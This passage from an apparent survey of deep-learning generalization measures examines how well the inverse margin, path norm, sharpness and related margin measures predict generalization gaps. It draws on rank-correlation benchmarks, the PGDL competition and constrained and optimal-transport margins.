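Zhang and Louis present these curves as coming from the same stress test they applied to the path norm, and that test used no early stopping. The lack of early stopping would fit the idea that γ is more stable when the training fit is matched. The time-course runs are evidence against that idea, because they also had no early stopping and the two optimizers still produced inverse-margin curves of nearly the same shape. Zhang (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis based partly on the same experiments, *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, that changing only the stopping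 rule made no significant qualitative difference to the path-norm curves. This is weak evidence about γ, because γ is tied to the training loss much more closely than the path norm is.

The kinks in the inverse margin are small compared with the changes in the path norm. With ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and small training sets, the path norm was around 10^5 under SGD and near 0.1 under Adam at the same learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought the path norm back above 10^5, while test error hardly changed.

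Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where one can set exactly which type of solution training finds. Suppose training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for p between 1 and 2. This norm is the p-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The ℓ_r norm of that solution levels off with more data when r is above 2(p − 1) and keeps changing in one direction when r is below it. For p = 1.75 the threshold is 1.5, so the Euclidean norm (r = 2) levels off and the sum of absolute values (r = 1) does not. How a norm responds to more data therefore depends on both the norm and the solution the optimizer finds. It remains a conjecture that this accounts for the path norm in deep networks.

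### Inflating the weights without changing the function

Networks trained with different optimizers may differ in ways that test error does not measure. Zhang and Louis ruled this out with a training schedule that changes a network's weights but not the function it computes. The schedule applies to networks in which a normalisation layer follows every trained layer, which makes all the trained weights scale-invariant.

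In such a network, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. To keep following the same path at the larger scale, each step must be c times as long, so the learning rate must be c² times as large. Zhang and Louis turn this into an exact schedule for SGD with momentum. Ordinary training uses a constant learning rate η₀ and constant weight decay. The altered run uses the learning rate

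η_t = η₀ · α^(−2t − 1)

with α slightly below 1, and a weight decay that shrinks over time to match. After t steps its weights are exactly α^(−t) times those of the ordinary run, and the two networks compute the same function at every step. The permitted values of α depend on the momentum, learning rate and weight decay.

With α = 0.9999, the weights are 2.7 times as large as in the ordinary run after 10,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, they are about 22,000 times as large, and the learning rate has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. Li and Arora introduced exponentially growing learning rates in 2019 as a substitute for weight decay, whereas the new version keeps the weight decay and adjusts it.

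For the experiment, Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST with a normalisation layer after each hidden layer and a fixed output layer. As the schedule became more aggressive, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed. The path norm divided by the margin also rose. One of the PAC-Bayes measures had looked fairly stable in the earlier tests with different optimizers and learning rates.

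They do not report the plain inverse margin, 1/γ, in this experiment, but the theorem implies that it would not change in exact arithmetic. Two networks that compute the same function have the same logits, and therefore the same γ.

The test keeps the output layer fixed, so it does not examine the inverse margin's weakness, its dependence on that layer's scale. Passing the test therefore shows that the inverse margin is robust to one kind of scale change, but ordinary training can produce both that kind and changes in the output layer's scale. Zhang and Louis suspect that Adam amplifies the late growth of the logits more than SGD does.

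### Whether a measure should react to the optimizer

Stability across optimizers is desirable only if the choice of optimizer makes no real difference. Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that it often does. The optimizer, learning-rate schedule and batch size help determine which classifier training produces, and a measure that ignores them could miss practical differences between training methods.

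Their preferred alternative is a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, which they estimate from the architecture and the data without training a network. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, the bound on test error was 10.1% under both optimizers and both stopping criteria. The measured test errors ranged from 1.4% with Adam to 2.5% with SGD, a difference the bound cannot reflect. Zhang considers this insensitivity a virtue in a predictor and says nobody should judge the bound on whether it explains the effects of optimizers.

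Zhang and Louis narrow their claim in response to the objection. They agree that a measure should change when the optimizer changes the learned function, but they object to measures that change a lot when only the scale of the weights changes, or when a small change in settings leaves test error and predictions essentially the same. They therefore recommend comparing optimizers at matched points, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, or using the exponential schedule.

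The reply is convincing for the exponential schedule, where the functions are identical. It is weaker for CMS, which matches runs on test error, not predictions. Two networks that each misclassify 800 of 10,000 test images could disagree on as many as 1,600 of them, so a measure that differs between them might reflect a real difference in what they learned. The vision transformers of Ruan and colleagues may be an example, because the optimizer with the largest margins also gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, which ordinary test error does not measure.

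A perfect predictor of the generalisation gap, however, would have to give equal values to two networks that both have zero training error and the same test error, because their gaps are equal. By this standard, a typical error factor of 1.23 is small but not negligible.

A measure can also predict generalisation within each optimizer but fail to do so across optimizers. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found this for sharpness in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*. They measured adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in training loss that a small change to the weights can cause, with the change scaled to the size of the weights. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs per optimizer. At a constant learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap within each optimizer (coefficients from 0.45 to 0.69). But Muon's average sharpness was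 0.82, against 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, without a correspondingly smaller gap. With a decaying learning rate, Muon had the sharpest solutions of the three, and the correlation within optimizers disappeared.

The published CMS scores do not separate these two situations for the inverse margin. They pool pairs that differ in optimizer, learning rate, stopping rule or several of these at once, so the factor of 1.23 could come mainly from any of them. Zhang's thesis proposes a more direct experiment, switching to a different optimizer just after a network first fits all its training data. If a measure then drifts in the opposite direction while test error stays the same, the optimizer is causing the drift. The thesis suggests this for measures in general, and it would be a simple way to find out whether Adam's slightly higher inverse margin in the time-course runs comes from its late updates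 or from the solution it had already reached.

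## How well the inverse margin predicts the generalisation gap

In the largest comparison that reports detailed scores for the inverse margin, the measure ranked networks by generalisation gap only slightly better than chance. Nearly all of its success came from ranking networks that differed in depth. It has not performed better in later comparisons.

### Scoring a ranking

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is an average score over all pairs of networks. A pair scores +1 if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap. If there are no ties, the fraction of pairs that the measure ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2, which is 60% when τ is 0.2.

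Consider four invented networks that differ in depth and learning rate.

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Gap (points) | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | low | 20 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | high | 18 | 0.12 |
| C | 8 | low | 12 | 0.04 |
| D | 8 | high | 10 | 0.05 |

The measure ranks all four pairs with different depths correctly and both pairs with equal depth incorrectly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. This value looks moderately good, although the measure predicts the wrong direction for the effect of the learning rate in both equal-depth pairs.

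Jiang and colleagues (2019) added a controlled version to expose such failures. They compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate), then average over all such groups to get a score ψ for that hyperparameter. Averaging ψ over the hyperparameters gives the final score, Ψ. In the example, ψ is 1 for depth (pairs A–C and B–D) and −1 for learning rate (pairs A–B and C–D), so Ψ is 0. The pairs A–D and B–C do not count because they differ in two settings.

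Dziugaite and colleagues use the sign-error, which is the share of pairs that a measure ranks incorrectly. For two runs with gaps G and G′ and measures C and C′, it is the average of

½ · [1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

where sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. They compute it separately for each "environment", a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, and then take the largest value, which they call the robust sign-error. In the example, the sign-error is 0 when depth changes and 1 when the learning rate changes. The average is 0.5, as for a coin toss, and the robust sign-error is 1.

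Plain τ can be misleading in real experiments too. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and at random when their depths are equal. On their networks, this measure would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11. Depth has a large effect on the gap, so it influences many of the pairs in τ, but it is only one of the seven hyperparameters averaged in Ψ. A measure that succeeds on one hyperparameter and does no better than chance on the other six cannot have a Ψ above 1/7, or about 0.14.

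### The 2019 comparison

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a network for every combination, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. All were convolutional networks of the Network-in-Network type, with two, four or eight blocks of layers. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSProp. The team ran the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

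The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the inverse margin and some other measures. "Spectral bound" is the margin bound based on spectral norms, with zero as the reference matrix. "Sharpness", their most successful measure, is large when a small change to the weights, relative to their size, is enough to raise the training error to 10%. The last column gives the score of a nearly perfect measure, which ranks networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

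| Hyperparameter varied | Inverse margin | Training loss | Spectral bound | Sharpness | True gap plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Dropout | −0.59 | −0.40 | −0.76 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.76 | 0.39 | −0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Optimizer | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Weight decay | −0.21 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
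| Width | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Ψ | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.43 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Overall τ | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The inverse margin has a Ψ of 0.12, about the same as the measure based only on depth. The inverse margin scores high on depth, but its other six scores average 0.015, which is no better than chance. It does worst on dropout. More dropout usually reduces the gap, but here it also tended to reduce the margins, so the inverse margin ranked about 80% of the dropout pairs incorrectly.

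SVHN shows a similar pattern. For this dataset, the study reports the median margin instead of the inverse margin, so a good predictor would have a negative score. The score was −0.93 for depth but averaged +0.09 for the other six, slightly in the wrong direction.

The inverse margin's scores above come from the main text, but the appendix lists the same numbers with every sign reversed. If the appendix were right, the inverse margin would be slightly worse than chance. The main text is probably right, because dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin should move the product's scores towards those of the inverse margin, and for all seven hyperparameters they moved in the direction that the main-text signs imply.

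#### Changing the optimizer

When only the optimizer changed, the inverse margin scored 0.22, which means it ranked about 61% of the pairs correctly. This result is better than it appears because optimizers made little difference to the gap in this study. Even the true gap scored only 0.37 with 2 points of noise added, and with 5 points it scored 0.17, less than the inverse margin. Jiang and colleagues had guessed that SGD would give the smallest gaps and RMSProp the largest, but this guess scored −0.06, no better than chance.

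The inverse margin therefore gives some information about how the choice of optimizer affects generalisation, but 61% is a weak result for one of the steadier measures in Zhang and Louis's audit.

#### Comparison with other measures

The spectral bound did far worse than the inverse margin. Its scores were negative for every hyperparameter, so networks with larger values of the bound usually had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest stretch of each layer may not be enough to capture a network's capacity.

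Dividing a norm by the margin hardly helped. Over five repetitions, it changed Ψ from −0.49 to −0.47 for the product of spectral norms and from 0.30 to 0.27 for the path norm.

Sharpness was the only measure in the table with a positive score for every hyperparameter, and its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the true gap with noise.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information knowing which of two networks has the higher value of a measure gives about which has the larger gap, once some hyperparameters are known. They calculated this for every choice of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the lowest result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The inverse margin scored 0.005 and sharpness 0.054. The test ignores whether higher values go with larger or smaller gaps, so the spectral bound scored 0.036 even though it mostly ranked networks backwards. Dziugaite and colleagues object that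 the test does not establish a causal link, because hyperparameters outside the chosen two can still affect both the measure and the gap.

### What the stopping rule does to a margin measure

In the 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues trained all networks to the same loss so that closeness of fit would not predict the gap. They used the loss rather than the training error because the error fluctuates more during training and no longer distinguishes between networks once it reaches zero. They left out data augmentation because networks trained with it generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so the loss alone would have identified them.

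This rule makes it harder for margin measures to score well. When two networks have the same mean loss, their robust margins differ mainly because the loss is spread differently over the examples, so the 2019 scores show how well this spread predicts the generalisation gap. The test is reasonable because the training loss is already available, and a margin measure is worth computing only if it adds information beyond that loss.

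The evidence that the inverse margin predicts the generalisation gap is weak. The small remaining differences in loss predicted the gap better, with a Ψ of 0.15 against 0.12 for the inverse margin. Some of the inverse margin's score may come from these same differences.

When Jiang and colleagues stopped training earlier, at a loss of 0.1, the Ψ of what appears to be the same sharpness measure fell from 0.52 to 0.26, while the path norm's Ψ rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35. The median margin had a Ψ of 0.005, so it was of no use in the controlled comparison.

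#### When the training fit varies

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks that did not share a common training loss. Most had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to make it misclassify them. The quantity to be predicted was the robust generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates on attacked test images and attacked training images.

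The training loss on attacked images had a τ of −0.78 with this gap, so networks that fitted the training data more closely tended to have larger gaps. A margin computed from predicted probabilities instead of logits had a τ of 0.79, so larger margins tended to go with larger gaps. This is the reverse of what margin theory suggests, and it probably reflects how closely each network fitted its training data.

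The inverse margin had a τ of 0.07 on unaltered images and 0.35 on attacked ones. The second figure is hard to interpret. Even the best networks classified only about 65% of attacked test images correctly, so a network with almost no gap must also have misclassified about a third or more of its attacked training images. Its γ was therefore negative, and the inverse-margin formula can give such a network a low value simply because it fits poorly. That low value still counts as a successful prediction, because the network's gap is small.

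Kim and colleagues also criticise Ψ, arguing that averaging over many groups can hide a relationship that holds under one training method, and citing how widely τ varies between groups. They prefer to fix one setting, such as the training method, and compute τ over all the networks that share it. But part of the variation they report is unavoidable, because a hyperparameter with only two options gives groups of two networks, and τ for two networks can only be +1 or −1.

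### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. A measure that is always right in 80% of environments and always wrong in the rest has a robust sign-error of 1 but an average sign-error of 0.2, which hides the failures.

They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. Every environment therefore has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of runs. They evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million rankings in total. All the networks used SGD with momentum, so the study provides no evidence about optimizers.

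Each gap is estimated from 10,000 test images, so Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs whose gaps were too close to rank reliably. Their formula puts the cutoff at a difference of about 2 percentage points. They gave more weight to pairs with larger differences and dropped environments with too few usable pairs. This filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures but left the worst cases unchanged.

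Each of the 24 measures, including the inverse margin, ranked every usable pair incorrectly in at least one environment. Judging a measure by its worst environment is a severe standard, since one bad environment among thousands is enough to fail it. Someone choosing between two networks may care more about how often a measure is right. But the results for individual hyperparameters show that many of the failures were not isolated.

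- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than a coin toss even on average. The inverse margin's success with depth in 2019 therefore did not carry over to these networks. On SVHN some measures, including the path norm, ranked every change in depth correctly.
- **Width.** Changing the width made so little difference to the gap that only 328 of 4,000 environments survived the filtering. In those, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1.
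- **Learning rate.** Measures based on weight norms did better than the others. The inverse margin contains no norm, and Dziugaite and colleagues class it separately, as a measure of the network's output.
- **Training-set size.** Most measures ranked these changes correctly, although some based on Frobenius norms failed for shallow, narrow networks.

The two studies may disagree about depth because their networks differed. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout, and many used weight decay, while the 2020 networks used neither. The smaller 2020 networks also overfitted CIFAR-10 heavily. If the relationship depends on such choices, it is a poor basis for comparing new architectures.

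Averaging again made the results look better. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change in one hyperparameter, such as depth from two blocks to three, the worst sign-error fell well below 1 for some measures, including the path norm divided by the margin.

### Credit for the size of the training set

The good results for training-set size say little about margins, because the factor of 1/√n in the 2020 formulas already favours the right answer.

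The parameter-count measure in the 2020 study, √(number of weights / n), can score well this way without using any information about the trained network. For a fixed architecture, the number of weights is constant, so the measure is proportional to 1/√n and ranks training-set sizes correctly whenever more data reduces the gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues reply that such success is not guaranteed, because the rest of the formula can grow with n and cancel the benefit, as happened with the Frobenius norms. The inverse-margin measure avoids that failure, but this is a modest achievement. A stronger test would check whether γ itself rises as the gap shrinks, or whether 1/(γ√n) predicts the size of the improvement better than 1/√n alone.

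### Shifted images and fine-tuned networks

The comparisons so far measured error on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, also tested the measures when the distribution changes. They evaluated more than 40 measures across 10,000 training configurations, using a small convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10. They used the ordinary test images and two benchmarks of corrupted and perturbed images.

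Nakai and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a fixed loss. As Jiang and colleagues had warned, this made the training loss informative. When they ran a version of the 2019 information test on a limited set of cases, Nakai and colleagues found that the loss scored 0.064 for the ordinary gap, the highest of all the measures, while the inverse margin scored 0.003.

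The order changed on corrupted images, where the inverse margin scored 0.041, second only to a form of sharpness at 0.046, and the training loss scored 0.009. This suggests that margins may be more informative about robustness to corruption than about ordinary generalisation. But 0.041 out of 1 is still a low score, and the test does not show whether larger margins went with smaller or larger gaps.

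Nakai and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on PACS and VLCS, two image collections that each draw on four sources. They left out one source at a time and measured the gap both on new images from the training sources and on images from the omitted source. The table shows the inverse margin's rank correlations with the gap.

| Collection and test images | Learning rate varied | Weight decay varied | Ψ | Overall τ |
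|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, training sources | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| PACS, omitted source | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| VLCS, training sources | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| VLCS, omitted source | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

No score is negative, but most are close to zero. Each overall τ is based on only 12 runs per omitted source, which give 264 pairs in total. The lowest τ, 0.04, corresponds to 137 pairs ranked correctly and 127 ranked incorrectly.

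Some other measures correlated much more strongly with the gap here. The distance of the weights from their starting values had a τ of 0.55 on PACS and 0.41 on VLCS for the training sources. In the 2019 study, the same kind of distance had a τ of −0.26, so a larger distance went with a smaller gap. The 2019 networks started from random weights, while these started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain the reversal. The correlation with sharpness also changed direction, as sharper networks tended to have larger gaps on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but smaller ones after fine-tuning.

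### Language models and untested architectures

Nakai and colleagues ran one small experiment on text with DistilGPT2, a compact language model that predicts the next word. They computed its margins from the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. When only the learning rate varied, the inverse margin had an average τ of 0.45. When only the batch size varied, the average was −0.73, so the measure ranked about 86% of those pairs incorrectly.

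The score for training loss changed sign in the same way, with values of 0.36 and −0.57. The inverse margin may therefore have mostly reflected how closely each model fitted its training text. In this experiment, whether a larger margin went with a smaller gap depended on which setting had changed.

DistilGPT2 is the only transformer that any of these groups trained for its comparison. Nakai and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to large modern transformers, because their budget allowed a wide hyperparameter search only with small and medium-sized models. Dziugaite and colleagues left out residual connections, which are standard in transformers, because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to networks that have them. None of the four groups used Muon as an optimizer, and the optimizer score from 2019 covers only SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSProp.

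## Margin distributions, hidden-layer margins and experiments that change the margin

The inverse-margin measure uses only one low percentile of a trained network's output margins. Its poor record at ranking networks could mean that margins have little to do with generalisation, or only that this measure leaves out the useful information. To find out, researchers have measured distances to the decision boundary instead of differences between logits, examined margins at hidden layers, and used more of the margin distribution. A few have changed the margin to see whether test error changes with it.

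### Predicting the gap from four layers

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the size of the generalisation gap, not just the order of the networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose four evenly spaced layers, namely the input and three hidden layers.
2. At each layer, estimate every training example's distance to the boundary with the first-order approximation, and drop the misclassified examples.
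3. Divide the distances by the square root of the layer's total feature variance.
4. Describe each layer's distribution by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark where the distribution ends if outliers are left out.
5. Take the logarithms of these 20 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the gap from them.

They trained 756 networks in three families and fitted a separate regression to each family. In each of ten rounds, they fitted the regression on 90% of a family and predicted the gaps of the other 10%. The score, R², is 1 minus the squared error of the predictions divided by the squared error of always guessing the average gap. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions with a larger squared error than always guessing the average score below zero.

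| Input to the regression | Plain networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-10 | ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All 20, not divided by feature variance | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| All 20, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Five numbers from the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
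| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | – | – |

These results are far better than any for the inverse margin. Using several layers mattered most for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where the best single layer scored only 0.33. Input-space margins can also rank networks in the wrong order. A network trained with 20% of its labels corrupted had a test accuracy of 55%, but its input-space margins were slightly larger than those of a network with 85% accuracy. Only the margins at deeper layers ranked the two correctly.

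The main objection is that the regression is fitted to the same kind of network whose generalisation gap it then predicts. Jiang and colleagues trained each configuration two or three times, so if they split the networks at random, nearly every held-out network had identical settings to one in the fitting set. The regression could then predict the gap accurately by using the margins to identify settings, such as strong weight decay, and matching them to their usual gap. It also needs new coefficients for each family, so it provides no fixed formula for a new architecture.

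The networks also fitted their training data to very different degrees. Jiang and colleagues created small generalisation gaps by using weight decay strong enough to lower training accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gaps ran from 1 to 75 points while test accuracy never exceeded 73%, so the network with the 1-point gap had a training accuracy of at most 74%. Training accuracy alone might have predicted much of the variation in the gap, but their table of baselines does not include it.

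### The 2020 competition

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition removed most of these advantages. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). They saw too few networks to fit a regression for each architecture. Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, so ranking by gap was practically the same as ranking by test accuracy.

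| Task | Architecture | Images | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86% |
| 2 | Network-in-Network | SVHN | 54 | 70–95% |
| 4 | Fully convolutional, batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68% |
| 5 | Fully convolutional, no batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25–67% |
| 6 | Network-in-Network | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58–74% |
| 7 | Network-in-Network | Oxford Pets | 48 | 45–52% |
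| 8 | VGG-like | FashionMNIST | 64 | 90–94% |
| 9 | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93% |

Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2, and a public leaderboard showed their scores on Tasks 4 and 5. Only the hidden Tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner. (There was no Task 3.)

The score was conditional mutual information (CMI), a version of the information test from the 2019 comparison. It was again the lowest result over all choices of known hyperparameters, but now multiplied by 100. A measure that ranks 60% of pairs correctly whichever hyperparameters are known scores 3, while 80% gives 28 and 90% gives 53. A score of 10 is therefore better than it looks, since it corresponds to ranking about 68% of pairs correctly. As in 2019, the score ignores direction, so a measure that ranks 80% of pairs wrongly also scores 28.

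No margin measure won. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, scored 22.9 on the hidden tasks by combining two measures: how well the features of each class cluster, and how accurate the network is on blends of two training images from the same class. The runners-up scored 10.2 by testing how well accuracy held up on altered training images.

Natekar and Sharma also entered hidden-layer margins, computed on blended images instead of the originals. These averaged 38.9 on the two leaderboard tasks, well above the 23.9 of their winning measure, and looked like the best available predictor. On the hidden tasks, which used new architectures and new images, the margins' score fell to 13.9, while the winning measure stayed at 22.9. The margins still scored higher than the runners-up.

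#### The regression on new networks

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) repeated the 2018 regression on the competition's networks, fitting it on two-thirds of each task's networks and testing it on the rest. With three hidden layers, R² was 0.93 or higher on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, 0.69 on Task 6, and between −0.85 and 0.24 on the other four.

All these networks had at least 99% training accuracy, so the high scores show that the 2018 success did not come only from differences in training fit. Some of the low scores came from having too few networks. On Task 9, adding the input layer gave the regression 20 coefficients to fit on 21 networks, and R² fell to −2,215. Keeping only two statistics per layer raised the scores on the four weak tasks to between 0.30 and 0.67. Tasks 7 and 8 stayed lowest, and Mouton suspects that their networks differ too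 little in test accuracy. All these regressions were still fitted to networks from the same task, so the objection about siblings also applies, in a weaker form.

Without a regression, someone has to choose a layer, and nobody has a rule for doing so in advance. Mouton averaged the distances at one layer and computed the rank correlation τ between that average and test accuracy. The first hidden layer did best overall, with an average τ of 0.51, against 0.35 for the last. But the last layer did better on Task 1 (0.83 against 0.58), and on Task 4 it barely correlated with test accuracy (0.11 against 0.80).

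When Mouton replaced the first-order approximation with an iterative search based on DeepFool, the average CMI of the first hidden layer changed only from 16.8 to 16.7, so poor distance estimates do not explain the result.

### Optimal-transport margins

In *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) divide margins by the k-variance, which reflects how the features within each class are arranged, whereas total feature variance pools all the training images. To compute the k-variance, they draw two random sets of k images from one class and compute their features at a chosen layer. They then pair each image in one set with an image in the other so that the total distance between paired features is as small as possible. The average distance between pairs is the optimal-transport cost, and the k-variance is the average of this cost over random draws.

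If one set has features 0 and 10 and the other has 1 and 11, the Wasserstein distance between the sets is only 1, although the features span 11 units. A class that forms a few tight clusters therefore has a small k-variance even when the clusters are far apart.

With the features held fixed, their bound is

error on unseen data ≤ s + average over classes of (Λ_c·V_c/ρ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where s is the share of training examples with margins of at most ρ. V_c is the k-variance of class c, with k equal to the number of training examples in that class, and Λ_c is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between features. The proof follows the Rademacher argument up to the ghost sample. If a function's slope is at most Λ_c, its averages on the sample and the ghost sample cannot differ by more than Λ_c times the cost of transporting one onto the other.

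The k-variance may shrink very slowly with more data. For features that fill 100 dimensions, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/100), so ten times as many images lower the guaranteed value by about 2%. For tightly clustered features, the rate is 1/√n. The bound is therefore smaller for networks whose features cluster by class.

The number that Chuang and colleagues compute differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem assumes fixed features, but the network learned its features from the same training images. Computing Λ_c exactly is also intractable, so they use the steepest slope at any training example, which can only underestimate it.

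Chuang and colleagues report beating older margins on six of the eight PGDL tasks, but they count the best of four new versions for each task. Using the same version for every task removes the advantage. First-layer margins have an average CMI of 17.4 when divided by k-variance, the new normaliser, and 17.3 when divided by plain feature variance. For a deep layer, the averages are 15.5 and 15.2. Dividing by k-variance links hidden-layer margins to a theorem but does not make them better predictors.

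In their results, the median output margin, computed from the logits without a normaliser, averaged 5.3. They summarised every distribution by its median, but the mean or other quantiles gave similar results. The choice of quantity and layer made much more difference than the choice of summary statistic.

### Distances in directions that matter

Mouton and colleagues returned to the input layer, where margins had seemed to predict generalisation least well. The nearest boundary point to an image usually looks identical to it, because tiny changes to many pixels are enough to flip the prediction. These changes can involve features that no real image has. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so a network's response to grey border pixels does not affect its test error.

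They therefore search for the boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions, and a standard rule for choosing how many to keep selected between three and eight, out of up to 3,072. The first-order estimate becomes

distance ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖P(∇z_y − ∇z_j)‖

where P keeps only the part of the slope that lies along the chosen directions. Take the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and the input (1, 1), whose distance from the boundary is 1.4. If the data vary mainly along the first coordinate, only the 3 counts, and the constrained margin is 7/3, or about 2.3.

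The method takes repeated small steps towards the boundary, keeps pixel values within their legal range, and averages the distance over 5,000 correctly classified training images. This takes one or two minutes per network. The changes to the images are now visible, and Mouton shows FashionMNIST pictures that gain faint sleeves as they cross into the "pullover" or "shirt" class.

The table gives the rank correlation between the mean distance and test accuracy.

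| Task | Input margin | First hidden layer | Constrained input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 8 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

The improvement comes from the choice of directions. On Task 1, margins along less important components correlated negatively with accuracy. As Mouton and colleagues added more components to the search, the correlation fell to that of the ordinary input margin.

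The average CMI scores below compare the main candidates. Schiff and colleagues' blended-image entry tracks how accuracy changes as training images are mixed in different proportions.

| Measure | Tasks 1, 2, 4, 5 | Tasks 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median output margin | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Output margin divided by spectral norms | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| First-layer distance, feature variance | 26.1 | 8.5 |
| First-layer distance, k-variance | 27.3 | 7.6 |
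| Hidden-layer margins on blended images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition winner | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Blended images, Schiff and colleagues | 23.1 | 24.2 |
| Constrained input margin | 29.1 | 27.2 |

The constrained margin has the highest score on the hidden tasks. Those tasks were public by 2023, but Mouton and colleagues say they developed the method using only the earlier tasks. This result is the best evidence that margins carry information about generalisation. Since the constrained margin is a single average per network, reducing margins to one number was not the main weakness.

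*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) extends the spectral bound to quantum neural networks and calls margin-based metrics "among the strongest predictors of generalization", which is a stronger claim than the scores in the table support. The constrained margin may deserve that description, but the spectrally normalised margin, on which the extension builds, has one of the lowest scores.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) defines a related quantity, the "generalization interval", which is a margin measured from an input in one chosen direction. Under a linear approximation, this interval is at least the output margin divided by the total rate at which the logits change in that direction. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the output margin and this rate, so a larger output margin implies a longer interval only if the rate does not grow with it.

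#### Where constrained margins fail

In 2023 Mouton and colleagues thought that depth was the only setting that caused problems on tasks where the method otherwise worked. On Task 1, networks with two and with six convolutional layers follow separate lines, so the same margin corresponds to different accuracies. The 2024 follow-up scored each hyperparameter separately and found less consistent results. When only weight decay varied, the constrained margin ranked every pair correctly on Task 9 but did slightly worse than chance on Task 4. Hidden-layer margins were just as inconsistent. Success depended on the combination of architecture and data, and no single setting explained the failures.

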